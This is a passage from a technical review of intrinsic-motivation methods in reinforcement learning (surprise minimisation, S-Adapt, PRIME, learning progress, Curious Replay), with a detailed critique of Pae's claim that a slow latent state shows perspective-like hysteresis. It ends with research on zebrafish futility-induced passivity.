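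A maze called HauntedHouse gives better evidence of goal-directed behaviour. Enemies chase the agent but cannot enter a room on the far side, and the doors on the way there move between episodes. The trained agent searches for the doors, accepting more surprise early on in return for much less later. It changes its route when the old one no longer leads to the room, so its behaviour depends on an outcome rather than a fixed sequence of moves. The agent learned this strategy only when Berseth and colleagues added a count-based exploration bonus to the SMiRL reward.

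The record can also specify a task. When the researchers started it with chosen Tetris boards, such as a box or a checkerboard pattern, the agent arranged its pieces to resemble them. These boards work like the built-in expectations in the reply to the dark-room problem, except that the designer chooses the boards. Even when the record starts empty, the designer influences the agent's behaviour by choosing what it observes, because only observed changes can be surprising.

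### Choosing a direction for each episode

In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues built two grid worlds, one where agents succeed when rewarded for seeking surprise and one where they succeed when rewarded for avoiding it. In Maze, only the agent moves, and its hidden task is to reach a goal. In Butterflies, the agent catches randomly moving butterflies by reaching their squares. The intrinsically rewarded agents get no external reward for reaching the goal or catching butterflies.

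The surprise minimiser stood still in Maze. In Butterflies it caught butterflies, because the grid has fewer possible arrangements when fewer objects are moving. The surprise maximiser explored Maze and reached the goal, but in Butterflies it avoided the butterflies, which kept them moving. Neither reward refers to goals or butterflies, but each makes its agent look as if it seeks or avoids them.

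Hugessen and colleagues' own agent, S-Adapt, chooses between the two rewards before each episode. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, where a player repeatedly picks among options with unknown average payoffs. At the end of episode $m$, it scores its choice by

$$f_m=\left|\frac{H(p^{(m)}_{\theta_T})-H(p^{\mathrm{rand}}_{\theta_T})}{H(p^{\mathrm{rand}}_{\theta_T})}\right|,$$

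where $H(p^{(m)}_{\theta_T})$ is the entropy of the final record for that episode and $H(p^{\mathrm{rand}}_{\theta_T})$ is the average for an agent that moves at random. A random agent does not respond to what happens, so a large difference in either direction suggests that the trained agent is controlling the entropy.

Suppose the random agent's entropy is 40 bits. Minimising surprise lowers it to 10, for a score of 0.75, while maximising raises it to 44, for a score of 0.1. S-Adapt will learn to prefer minimising. Before each episode, it adds a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{\log t/N(a)}$ to the average score of each direction $a$, where $t$ is the number of choices so far and $N(a)$ is the number of times it chose that direction. The bonus makes it occasionally retry the neglected direction. Dividing both scores by the random agent's entropy doesn't change which is larger, but it does change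 their size relative to the bonus.

S-Adapt settled on maximising surprise in Maze and minimising it in Tetris, where it consistently survived for the full 200 steps. It also chose minimising on the 32 by 32 Butterflies map and caught more than half of the butterflies. Each result is an average over five runs of 10 million steps.

On the 10 by 10 Butterflies map, however, S-Adapt chose to maximise surprise. Even the random agent catches most of the butterflies there, so minimising entropy changes little, and avoiding butterflies makes about as large a difference as catching them. S-Adapt also avoided butterflies when Hugessen and colleagues filled the large map with them, and it switched back and forth at middling densities. This behaviour fits its score, which measures influence over entropy and doesn't include catching butterflies. The agent's apparent goal can therefore reverse when only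 the number of butterflies changes.

S-Adapt was then tested on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games not designed around entropy. In Freeway and Breakout, its game scores were close to those of an agent trained on the score. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, the random agent and the score-trained agent had similar entropy, so controlling entropy gave little guidance about how to play. In the original Freeway, with images as observations, the score-trained agent did best, S-Adapt did slightly better than the surprise maximiser, and the surprise minimiser scored zero.

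*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) also found in simulations that no single intrinsic motivation worked best in every environment, and that random dynamics and fatal dangers changed how well each one worked.

### Surprise that learning can remove

Another approach is to divide surprise into a part that learning can remove and a part that it cannot. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes an older shift of this kind in research on curiosity, from rewarding whatever surprises the agent to rewarding what it is coming to understand. Furutanpey and Dustdar apply the idea in a method called PRIME. Their target for action $a$ in state $s$ is

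$$U(s,a)=\mathrm{Gain}(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Noise}(s,a).$$

The first term is the expected information gain about the environment's rules from seeing the next state. The second is a weight $\lambda$ times the entropy that the next state would still have if the agent knew the rules.

Suppose a button either always turns a light white or always turns it black, and the agent considers both equally likely. The first press gives 1 bit of information and involves no randomness, so its value is 1. The agent knows that a second button picks the colour by a fair coin toss, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the value of pressing it is −0.5. After one press of the first button, the agent knows its effect, so pressing it again is worth 0, but the agent still prefers it to the coin toss. Furutanpey and Dustdar argue that a single reward can therefore make an agent seek surprise while it has something to learn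 and prefer more predictable outcomes afterwards.

The working system approximates the first term with a count. An action tried $N$ times earns

$$\kappa\gamma^2\tanh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N+1}}\right),$$

with $\kappa=0.5$ and a discount factor $\gamma=0.9$. Before any rescaling, that is about 0.23 for an untried action and 0.004 after 99 tries. A penalty for variable outcomes stands in for the second term. The system reduces or cancels the penalty if the next few steps promise enough novelty.

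Several parts of this reward depend on networks that keep learning, so the reward could change at every step even in a fixed environment. Furutanpey and Dustdar therefore freeze everything that defines the reward for a window of 1,000 steps, then update it for the next window. Within a window, an exact round of the standard value update multiplies the largest remaining error by at most 0.9, so repeated updates converge on one solution. The reward may still jump between windows even when the environment hasn't changed. The drawback of longer windows is that the agent's policy drifts further from the frozen one that PRIME uses to calculate parts of the reward.

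They tested PRIME on 10 by 10 versions of the same two worlds, with six butterflies and 15 runs per method. The Maze column below gives each method's highest success rate over 20 consecutive episodes, averaged across runs. The "Disagreement" agent is rewarded when the predictions of several models differ.

| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Peak success rate in Maze |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random moves | 2.29 | 0.00 |
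| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| External reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |

PRIME and RND each did reasonably well in both worlds with one set of settings. RND was slightly worse than PRIME in Butterflies and better in Maze. Furutanpey and Dustdar chose PRIME's settings with both worlds in mind but left the other methods at their published defaults. They did not test S-Adapt. Their Butterflies runs lasted 250,000 steps, one fortieth of the training Hugessen and colleagues used, so the SMiRL figures in the two papers are not directly comparable.

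PRIME's counting method also helps to explain the catches. It keeps a separate count for each combination of the agent's row, column, action and number of butterflies left. Every catch lowers that last number, which at first makes all the squares and actions count as new again. PRIME can therefore catch butterflies because it seeks novelty, while Hugessen and colleagues' surprise minimiser does so to avoid it. An observer who saw only the catches could not tell which reward had produced them.

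These tests contained little lasting noise to penalise, since caught butterflies do not come back and the randomness therefore fades during an episode. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that they have not tested active avoidance of lasting noise. The count would also need replacing in large or continuous environments. Two of their mathematical results are that the reward estimates become accurate and that exploration eventually gives way to pure noise avoidance. Both depend on assumptions that the paper does not establish for the running system.

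Late in training, PRIME's success rate in Maze fell to 0.04, and the other intrinsically rewarded agents also declined. Furutanpey and Dustdar interpret this as the expected result of running out of novelty, since an agent that has explored the maze has no reason to keep visiting the goal. The agent's own reward had changed, though someone who saw only the falling success rate might suspect that the maze had.

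Hou and colleagues avoid estimating randomness and reward a drop in prediction error. In their method, learning-progress monitoring, one network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates the error that the first network's previous version would have made. The reward is

$$r_t=g_\phi(o_t,a_t)-\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the logarithm of the current prediction error and $g_\phi$ estimates the logarithm of the previous one. If an update reduces the error from 0.08 to 0.02, the reward is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If the error on television static is 0.5 before and after, the reward is zero.

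Under certain assumptions, including normally distributed noise, Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained, and that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain. That is a stronger claim than the bound, because a lower bound still allows a small gain to earn more reward than a larger one.

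In the first test, an image of a 0 always led to the same image, while a 1 led to a random image of another digit. The learning-progress reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 steps. A rival method that subtracts estimated noise from its prediction error took about 400 steps, and for a while it favoured the random transition. In a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 states, learning-progress agents visited the most states when one wall showed static (1,434) and when the idle action produced a random picture (1,340). Without noise, agents rewarded for distance from earlier states visited the most (1,276).

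The pattern was similar in MountainCar, where a car must build momentum to climb a hill. Without noise, four other agents explored more than the learning-progress agent. With noise, the learning-progress agent covered 67% of the states and the next best agent 61%, a small difference given the spread across only five runs. The evidence suggests that learning progress helps protect exploration against noise, but not that it is the best way to explore in every setting.

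In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning-progress reward gradually faded, then rose sharply after about 20 million steps, when the agent entered a region it had not seen before.

### Changing the environment during a run

The main tests of SMiRL, S-Adapt, PRIME and learning-progress monitoring all compare separate environments or separate noise conditions. Hugessen and colleagues leave to future work agents that can adapt at any time, instead of only between episodes. Vieira (2026), in *Endogenous Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Curiosity*, describes a method for nonstationary environments but tests it on two standard tasks, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs.

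The formulas give some idea of what a regime shift would do. SMiRL's record weights every step of an episode equally, so it adapts more slowly the longer the old regime has lasted. Suppose the probability that a cell is full rises steadily from 0 to 1 during an episode. When the true probability reaches 0.5, the record's estimate is 0.25. If the probability falls from 1 to 0 instead, the estimate at 0.5 is 0.75. Both estimates stay the same if the change is ten times slower, so this is hysteresis in the strict sense, caused by averaging alone. It disappears when a new episode starts. A record that gave recent steps more weight would only lag, and its error would shrink as the change slowed.

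PRIME's count has a different weakness. If somebody swapped two of the agent's controls, the count for each familiar square and action would stay high, so the novelty reward would stay low even though the agent had something new to learn. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes the option of shrinking an intrinsic reward on a fixed schedule, which can cause the same problem because little incentive to explore remains if the environment changes late.

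Learning progress would be negative at first. If a shift raised the error in one place from 0.02 to 0.08, the reward there would be about −1.39 until the networks updated. The agent would have a reason to avoid the changed place just when it needed data from there, although the reward could turn positive once learning began.

In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023) changed an environment during a run without external reward. Their agent explored an empty, walled arena in a 3D simulation for 500,000 steps. A magenta ball then appeared near the centre without any signal to the agent, which had never seen that colour. The agent took ten times as long to touch the ball as an agent that had the ball from the start, even though it used Plan2Explore, a method that rewards disagreement between predictive models and so should have attracted it to a new object.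 Animals, by contrast, approach an object sooner if it appears after they have explored the place without it.

Kauvar and colleagues traced the delay to how the agent learns from stored experience. It trains its model of the world on samples drawn evenly from the past, then trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. If the agent keeps all its experience, less than 2% of the samples come from the changed arena 10,000 steps after the ball appears. The model still represented the ball poorly after the agent had seen it for tens of thousands of steps, and a policy cannot learn much about an object that barely appears in the sequences it trains on.

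Their remedy, Curious Replay, changes which memories the agent trains on. Memory $i$ gets the priority

$$p_i=c\beta^{v_i}+(|\mathcal{L}_i|+\epsilon)^\alpha,$$

where $v_i$ is the number of times the agent has already trained on it, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the model's error on it, and the other symbols are constants. New and poorly predicted memories therefore come up more often. This made the agent more than six times better at interacting with the ball, in a comparison with seven runs per method. The rule for the intrinsic reward had not changed, so the original delay came from the agent's outdated model. With a single abrupt change in one direction, the experiment cannot show whether this was a lag or hysteresis in the strict sense. Removing the ball again, or introducing it gradually, would help to tell them apart.

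Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, also changed the rules during a run, but their agent did not choose its actions. It moved through 16 connected rooms as doors opened at random. The simulation switched without warning to another arrangement of the same rooms, and neither arrangement offered a reward. The paper uses "surprise minimisation" to mean changing a belief so that the same observation would be less surprising next time, which gives the agent no reason to seek out rooms where little surprising happens.

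They measure surprise by comparing the agent's current belief with the belief that an observer without prior opinions would form from the new observation alone. A confident agent is therefore more surprised than an unsure one by the same unlikely event. Surprise sets a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the discount factor), which controls how much the new observation replaces the old belief. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 21 to the room where a move used to lead and 1 to the room where it leads now. After one move to the new room, ordinary counting would change these weights to 21 and 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, they become 3 and 1.9.

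In the experiment, surprise fell as the agent learned the layout, then jumped when the layout switched. The jump raised $\gamma$, so the agent gave less weight to what it had learned about the old layout. In a simpler task, the agent estimated an average that sometimes changed without warning, and its errors were smaller with this rule than with any fixed weight. Its estimates were less steady when the average rarely changed, because chance variation could also look like a shift.

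## A predicting agent in a grid whose noise is reversed

Kauvar and colleagues added a ball to their agent's surroundings, whereas Pae changed only the observation noise in a grid world. After training an agent there without external reward, Pae repeatedly reversed which side of the grid was noisy. The agent has a slow internal state that policy training does not directly alter. Pae reports that this state shows hysteresis when the noise is reversed, and argues that the state is a minimal computational counterpart of a subjective perspective.

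### The grid and the two latent states

The grid has three zones side by side, each 5 squares wide and 9 high. The agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. At each step it receives eight numbers, one for each neighbouring square. The zones differ only in how noisy these numbers are. The noise parameter $\sigma$ is 0.6 in the left zone, 0.3 in the middle and 0.05 on the right.

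A small network turns the eight numbers into a fast latent state, $z_t$, which changes as quickly as the observations do. The slow latent state, $g_t$, is a vector of 12 numbers. At each step, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is a network that combines new input with its own previous state, takes in $z_t$ and the agent's last action and proposes a new value $h_t$. The agent then moves $g$ only part of the way towards it:

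$$g_t=(1-d)\,g_{t-1}+d\,h_t.$$

The damping constant $d$ lies between 0 and 1, but Pae does not give its value. If it were 0.1, $g$ would cover a tenth of the distance at each step.

The policy chooses actions using a mixture of $z_t$, $g_t$ and the last action. A separate network, the decoder, predicts the next observation from only $g_t$ and a candidate action $a$. Anything that helps the agent predict therefore has to pass through $g$.

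### The four loss terms

Training minimises a sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+0.25\,\mathcal L_{\text{smooth}}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{actor}}-0.01\,\mathcal H.$$

The prediction loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$, is the mean squared difference between the next observation and the agent's forecast of it. The decoder makes one forecast for each of the five actions, and the loss uses their average, weighted by the probability the policy gives to each action. This average does not depend on which action the agent then takes, so the loss trains the decoder only indirectly on what each action does. For example, if the agent is equally likely to go left or right, and the next reading will be 0 on the left and 1 on the right, the correct forecasts average 0.5. Swapping the two forecasts gives the same average and therefore the same loss. This limitation may matter little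 in a grid whose zones differ only in noise.

The smoothness loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{smooth}}$, is the mean squared change in $g$ since the previous step. It penalises quick movement and is used in addition to the damping.

The actor loss trains the policy. It compares $c_t$, the squared error of the forecast for the action the agent took, with a running average $b_t$. An action followed by a smaller error than usual should become more likely. As printed, the loss is $-(c_t-b_t)\log\pi(a_t|s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the policy's input, and minimising it would favour actions with larger errors. *Same World, Differently Given* (Pae, 2026), a follow-up with a similar agent, uses $b_t-c_t$ instead. This fits the behaviour Pae describes, so the earlier sign is probably a mistake.

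The last term, $\mathcal H$, is the entropy of the policy. The formula subtracts it, so training favours some variety in the agent's actions and makes the agent less likely to settle on one action too early.

A gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight of a network to lower the loss. Pae blocks the gradients of the actor and entropy terms before they reach $g$, so those terms never adjust $g$ to make the agent act better. Pae does this to avoid what happens in an ordinary recurrent agent trained on reward, where the memory is shaped partly to serve the policy. The separation is incomplete, because the policy still determines where the agent goes, and so which observations $g$ learns from, and its probabilities weight the forecasts in the prediction loss.

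Pae trained five agents from different random seeds, each for 200 episodes of 240 steps. Every episode began in the centre of the middle zone with $g$ reset. (The loss weights above come from the published paper. In the July follow-up, Pae lists 0.25 for the actor term and 0.001 for entropy, and describes them as inherited unchanged.)

### Why the agent moves to the quiet zone

In the first 20 episodes, the agents spread their time over all three zones. By episodes 180 to 200, they spent almost all of it in the quiet zone. Pae describes an agent that "implicitly seeks a niche in which its internal predictive model remains stable", but this goal is written explicitly into the loss function.

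In the follow-up, Pae states that $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. If the same holds here, even a perfect forecaster would have an average squared error of 0.36 in the left-hand zone, 0.09 in the middle and 0.0025 on the right, because the noise is unpredictable. The agent can lower this minimum error only by moving, and going from the left-hand zone to the right-hand one divides it by 144.

The actor loss covers only the next observation, so the agent learns which way to go mainly at the borders between zones. Assume that the columns are numbered from 1 to 15 and that the noise belongs to the squares the agent observes. In column 9, all eight neighbours are in the middle zone and the unavoidable error is 0.09. In column 10, three of the neighbours are in the quiet zone, which lowers the average error to 0.057. It is 0.035 in column 11 and 0.0025 in column 12. Each of these steps to the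 right lowers the error, so the actor loss makes such steps more likely.

The agent's intrinsic reward therefore favours settling in the quiet zone, a mild form of the dark-room problem. The comparison of early and late episodes fits this account, since the early ones all fall within the 50 episodes before the actor term takes effect. A run with the term off throughout would show whether any of the preference arises without it. Even with the term on, one of five agents in the follow-up settled near the noisy edge instead.

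Pae leaves out external reward because it would tie the agent's internal states to success at a task, making it hard to separate a general way of interpreting the world from the pursuit of a goal. Prediction error is more neutral in that it specifies no target square, but it still ranks some zones above others.

The label "reward-free" is harder to defend for a later version of the agent. *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents* (Pae, 2026) adds a simulated body whose condition is a hidden number that rises near the top of the grid and falls near the bottom. The agent learns to predict how this number would change if it repeated each action for several steps. The environment calculates the correct answers, and a further loss term moves the policy towards actions with better predicted effects. With this term, agents spent a median of 69.0% of their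 time in the top right-hand zone, where observations are less noisy and the body's condition improves, compared with 38.4% without it.

Pae argues that the predictions are not a substitute for reward, because the agent learns them from changes in the body and need not act on them without the extra term. But when the term is present, the agent learns to pursue a quantity that the designer defined and the environment supplied, which comes close to an external reward for looking after the body.

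### What happens when the noise is reversed

The main test begins with 150 steps under the training conditions, which Pae calls regime A. For the next 550 steps, the noise alternates every 40 steps between regime A and regime B. In regime B, the left-hand zone has $\sigma=0.05$ and the right-hand zone has $\sigma=0.6$, while the middle stays at 0.3.

To follow $g$ with a single number, Pae averages it over each regime and draws an axis from one average to the other. The g-score is the position of $g$ along that axis:

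$$\text{g-score}(t)=\langle g_t,\hat u\rangle,$$

where $\hat u$ is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1. For each agent, Pae takes the median g-score at each step after a switch, and then the median across the five agents. The score rises gradually after a switch from A to B and falls after a switch from B to A. The entropy of the policy fluctuates a good deal after both, with little difference between the two directions. Pae concludes that $g$ carries a history of the regimes while the policy merely reacts.

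The results do not include the agents' positions during the test. Regime B is the mirror image of regime A, so the grid as a whole is no noisier, although Pae interprets the rising score as a shift towards a less predictable environment. Only an agent that stays on the right gets noisier observations. An agent at the near edge of the right-hand zone could reach the newly quiet zone in six moves, well within the 40 steps, and its observations would then be as predictable as before. An agent well inside the middle zone would observe no change.

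The agents may well have stayed on the right. Training never reversed the noise, so going right was a good policy in every episode, and an agent that had learned only to go right would stay in what had become the noisiest zone. If the agents crossed the grid after each switch, $g$ might have been following their position. The zones the agents occupied during the test would show which happened, and whether the agents seek quiet observations or move right out of habit.

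Policy entropy does not provide this information. If the policy gives "right" a probability of 0.8 and each of the other four actions 0.05, its entropy is 1.12 bits. The entropy would be the same if the agent reversed direction and gave "left" 0.8 instead. A flat entropy curve can therefore occur whether the agent's behaviour stays the same or reverses completely.

### Why Pae calls *g* a perspective

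Phenomenology is the branch of philosophy that studies the structure of experience from the first-person point of view. Pae uses a distinction made by Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, between what an experience is about and how its object appears. The same half-filled glass may appear sufficient to one person and lacking to another. Pae calls this way of appearing a perspective, and treats it as part of the experience itself rather than a judgement made after first seeing a neutral glass.

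Pae bases the agent's design on four features of perspectives that he or she finds in the phenomenological literature. A perspective affects everything at once, as anxiety makes even neutral events seem threatening, so $g$ feeds into every choice of action. People usually see the world through a perspective without noticing it, so the agent does not inspect $g$, and action training does not adjust it. A perspective changes how people interpret the same information. For example, an optimist gives more weight to signs of acceptance than a pessimist does. Finally, a perspective lasts, like a habit, but can change slowly with experience.

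Pae holds that the architecture provides all of these features except persistence, which needs an experiment. But the architecture provides persistence too, because damping limits how far $g$ can move in one step and the smoothness loss penalises movement. The experiment shows that these measures work, but it would have been surprising if $g$ had changed as quickly as the policy.

The architecture also produces only part of the effect on information. The encoder computes $z$ without using $g$, so the same observation produces the same $z$ whatever the agent's history. Only later stages, such as the policy, can treat that $z$ differently depending on the history. Pae acknowledged this gap in the follow-up and added a connection from $g$ back to the encoder.

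A more modest interpretation is that $g$ is a slow estimate of how noisy the observations are. Pae denies that $g$ is a belief about the hidden state of the environment, like the chessboard robot's list of possible squares. In the follow-up, Pae argues that two ideal reasoners with the same belief should behave identically however they arrived at it, while a perspective keeps traces of how it was formed. This distinguishes $g$ from an ideal belief, but real estimates are rarely ideal, and a slow one also keeps traces of the past for a while. Pae's description of $g$, "What kind of world do I believe I am still in?", would fit such an estimate just as well.

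Pae claims that direction-dependent hysteresis may be a measurable signature of something like a perspective, so it is important to know whether the agent has hysteresis at all. Pae does not claim that the agent is conscious or has full subjectivity.

### A filter that gives a similar curve

Take the damping equation by itself and replace the GRU's proposal with a single number that is 0 in regime A and 1 in regime B. Assume that $d=0.1$. After a switch, the gap between this simple filter and its new target shrinks by 10% at each step:

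| Steps after the switch | Share of the gap that remains |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 40 | 1.5% |

After a switch from A to B, the filter's output rises gradually towards 1. After a switch back, it falls towards 0 at the same rate. This matches the verbal description of Pae's result, a gradual rise in one direction and a gradual fall in the other, although the filter only averages its recent inputs. A smaller $d$ would make the filter slower. At $d = 0.02$, 45% of the gap would remain after 40 steps.

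This delay is a lag because the difference it causes between the outputs for rising and falling inputs goes to zero as the input changes more slowly. If the input rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 400 steps, the filter ends up following it 9 steps behind, so the output is about 0.48 when the input reaches 0.5. If the input falls from 1 to 0 at the same speed, the output at 0.5 is about 0.52. Over 4,000 steps, the two values are 0.498 and 0.502. The gap in SMiRL's equally weighted record, by contrast, did not shrink as the change became slower.

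Hysteresis in the strict sense needs something more, such as feedback strong enough to hold a state in place. A single unit with the rule $x_{t+1}=\tanh(2x_t+u)$ has such feedback. After its input $u$ returns to zero, however slowly, $x$ stays at about 0.96 if $u$ was strongly positive before and at about −0.96 if it was strongly negative. The unit leaves the upper state only when $u$ drops below about −0.53.

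A GRU can contain this kind of feedback because its proposal depends on its own previous state. Pae's agent may therefore have hysteresis in the strict sense, but a gradual rise and fall does not establish it. Pae sets a stricter standard by requiring the two curves to differ in shape, not just in size. That would rule out the simple filter, whose curves match once one is flipped. The paper describes the curves as asymmetric and shows the spread between agents, but it does not measure how much the curves differ after a flip. Even a clear difference might only mean that $g$ updates faster on noisy observations than on quiet ones, which would produce two unequal lags.

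In the follow-up, Pae says that in the earlier work $g$ "lagged behind" changes in the environment by tens of episodes. It did lag, but a delay of tens of episodes is hard to reconcile with the main test, in which the regime changed every 40 steps.

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents* illustrates how little memory a loop requires.

In this 2026 study, language-model agents have an explicit number for mood, which falls and then recovers during a conversation. The study measures hysteresis as the area between the falling and recovering paths. This area is 0 for an agent with no memory, but 4.36 when each value simply carries over part of the last one, much as in the filter. Adding momentum raises it to 6.85 or 21.19, depending on the amount. A nonzero area shows that a system has some memory, but not that the effect would persist if the change were slower.

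### How the g-score is built

The g-score has a built-in advantage over policy entropy. Its axis runs from the average $g$ in the other regime to the average in regime B, so if Pae computed the axis from the same steps that the score is averaged over, the score must be higher on average in regime B.

This would be true even if $g$ had nothing to do with the regimes. If $g$ were 12 independent random numbers at every step, each with a standard deviation of 1, its averages over the 275 steps in each regime would typically differ by about 0.29 by chance, and the g-score would be higher in regime B by exactly that difference. Successive values of the real $g$ resemble each other, which makes chance differences larger. The choice of axis can therefore explain why the g-score moves in the direction it does, and the damping can explain why it moves gradually.

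Policy entropy has no such axis. It is a single number that was not chosen for how well it separates the regimes. A fairer comparison would treat the policy's five action probabilities as a vector and build an axis for them in the same way. It would also compute both axes from some of the switches and test them on the rest. If $g$ still separated the regimes much better than the policy did, Pae's contrast between the two would be better supported.

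### Slower switching and less damping

The most direct test of hysteresis is to change the noise more slowly. Pae planned additional runs with a switch every 20 and every 80 steps, but the paper gives results only for 40. With $d=0.1$, the simple filter would have 12% of the gap left after 20 steps and about 0.02% after 80, so those runs could show whether $g$ behaves like the filter. A better test would raise and lower the noise gradually, at several speeds, while holding the agent on one square so that its position could not affect the result. If the difference between the two directions levelled off above zero as the changes became slower, that would be evidence of strict hysteresis.

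Setting $d$ to 1 would remove the damping and leave only the GRU's own memory. If the slow curves then disappeared, the damping would be the likely cause. The follow-up comes close to this test by comparing agents that choose their own update rate at each step, between 0.03 and 0.30, with agents whose rate is fixed at 0.05 or 0.80. At 0.05, the length of the vector $g$ keeps growing over 150 episodes. At 0.80 it stays roughly flat, and with the adaptive rate it grows and then levels off. Pae takes this as evidence that the adaptive agents differ from generic recurrent networks.

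The update formula explains part of the pattern. In this version, a normalisation step gives each proposal a length of $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, unless training changes the scale. At a rate of 0.80, $g$ consists mostly of the latest proposal, so its length stays between about 2.1 and 3.5 from the first step. At 0.05, $g$ is an average over roughly the last 20 proposals. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, so $g$ lengthens as the proposals align. A flat length therefore does not show that $g$ has accumulated little structure. The length can grow without bound, as Pae says it does at 0.05, only if training keeps increasing the scale.

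The follow-up also tests whether a disturbance has a lasting effect after conditions return to normal. Some agents had 50 undisturbed episodes, then 50 with brief distortions of their observations, then another 50 undisturbed. Others had no distortions. Between the first and last blocks, the median update rate fell by 0.044 in the disturbed group and by 0.003 in the other. An analysis that accounted for agents sharing the same initial training estimated the difference at 0.028, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.003 to 0.058. Pae rightly calls this directional evidence and not a confirmed effect. The networks that update $g$ also kept training throughout, so any lasting effect could be in their weights instead of in $g$ itself.

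### An untrained network

Another control would run the same test on a network with random weights. Its $g$ would probably respond to the reversal, because a unit's average output can depend on the noise in its input even without learning. Suppose one unit in the encoder computes $\tanh(x)$, and its input is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.6. Its average output is 0.65. If the input is equally likely to be 0.95 or 1.05, the average output is 0.76, although the average input is still 1. A slow average of many such units would drift after each reversal and could produce a g-score that rises and falls.

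It is less obvious why *training* should make $g$ represent the noise. The forecast with the lowest squared error is the average of the possible observations, and changing the noise does not change that average. Knowing the noise level can still help indirectly, for example by indicating how much weight to give the latest reading.

Pae has not published an untrained control for the g-score, but the July follow-up includes one for $\Phi_r$, which measures how much more information a whole latent state carries about its own future than its parts carry separately. The follow-up runs 30 trained and 30 untrained agents for 500 steps at a time. For the trained agents, $\Phi_r$ averages 1.42 in $g$ and 0.011 in $z$. Shuffling the order of the steps reduces the value for $g$ to 0.009, so it depends on how $g$ develops over time. But the untrained networks average 2.98 in $g$, about twice as much.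 Pae concludes that the recurrent architecture produces most of the signal and that a high $\Phi_r$ is not a sign of learning.

Training does change how the total is made up. When the noise is reversed at step 320, the component in which the whole state predicts its parts falls by 1.36 in untrained networks and by 0.23 in trained ones. The component in which the whole predicts the whole rises by 0.51 in untrained networks and barely changes in trained ones. By this measure, an untrained $g$ responds more strongly to the reversal than a trained one. Pae compares the steps before and after the reversal but does not report the same comparison for runs with constant noise, so some of the change could come from the passage of time.

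Pae acknowledges that this experiment cannot separate the effects of a perspective from those of learned recurrence in general, and proposes comparisons with other recurrent latent states and with agents whose gradients are not blocked. An earlier project plan, CEAR Lab's *Perspective Architectures for Coherent & Attuned Artificial Agency*, included matched runs of agents without a perspective latent and a test that erased part of an agent's memory during a run, but the February paper reports neither.

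### Changing *g* directly

Pae's original paper proposes intervening on $g$ while holding everything else fixed. An experimenter could, for instance, leave a trained agent in the quiet zone under regime A, replace its $g$ with the average $g$ from regime B, and record the action probabilities. If they changed consistently, $g$ would have a causal influence on behaviour; otherwise, the slow curve would be a record of past conditions with little effect on what the agent does.

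In the follow-up, Pae intervened on perception in this way. The new connection lets $g$ scale and shift each of the 16 numbers in $z$. Pae gave the encoder 25 fixed observations, once with $g$ from late in a run and once with $g$ set to zero. Between the two conditions, the main direction of variation in the encoded observations turned by a median of 25.5 degrees, and by at least 14.7 degrees in each of the 30 runs. The same observations therefore produce different internal states when $g$ is different. Some difference was expected, since Pae built the connection for this purpose and training had shaped it. The zero value of $g$ also did not come from a different history.

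Behaviour hardly changed between the first and last blocks of that experiment. The median total variation distance between their distributions of time over the zones was 0.030. Pae had frozen the policy network, which made large changes less likely, though the policy still received the altered $z$ and $g$. It is still unknown whether $g$ would affect behaviour more strongly if the policy kept learning.

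In another test, on the version with a simulated body, Pae lowered the body variable by 0.08 at each of 20 consecutive steps, then compared $g$ over the next 80 steps with its value in an undisturbed run. The median displacement of $g$ was 0.25 in the full agent and 0.04 in an agent whose errors in predicting its body could not reach $g$. Pae attributes the displacement to the agent's history, because the shock had ended before this comparison began.

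The shock's effect on the body outlasted the shock itself because the body variable loses only 0.5% of its value per step. If the agent follows the same path in both runs, the body variable differs between them by about 1.5 just after the shock and still by about 1.0 after 80 steps. The average difference over that period is about 1.26, close to the median of about 1.25 that Pae reports. Throughout the supposed recovery, the agent was still receiving signals from a body in worse condition, so $g$ may have been responding to the body's current state rather than to a memory of the shock. To test for memory, the experiment would have to restore the body variable to its undisturbed value before measuring $g$.

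## Simulated zebrafish that stop swimming when swimming has no effect

In Pae's grid world, a step to the right moves the agent right however noisy its observations are. With larval zebrafish, experimenters can change whether the animal's actions have any effect. These fish hold their position in a stream by swimming against any drift they see. The experimenter holds the fish in place and shows it moving stripes, so that a current seems to be carrying it backwards. In the closed-loop condition, a computer detects each attempt to swim and moves the stripes as if the fish had gone forward. In the open-loop condition, the stripes keep drifting whatever the fish does.

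In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, Mu, Bennett and colleagues (2019) found that after tens of seconds of useless swimming, the fish became passive for about as long, then tried again. Biologists call this futility-induced passivity. The switch from closed to open loop is a regime shift after which actions no longer have any effect, like disconnecting the chessboard robot's motors.

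Mu and colleagues recorded most of the neurons and radial astrocytes in the brain while this happened. Astrocytes are glia, brain cells that do not fire electrical impulses but whose calcium level rises and falls. Each time a swim failed, a group of neurons that release norepinephrine raised the calcium in the astrocytes, until the astrocytes activated other neurons that suppress swimming.

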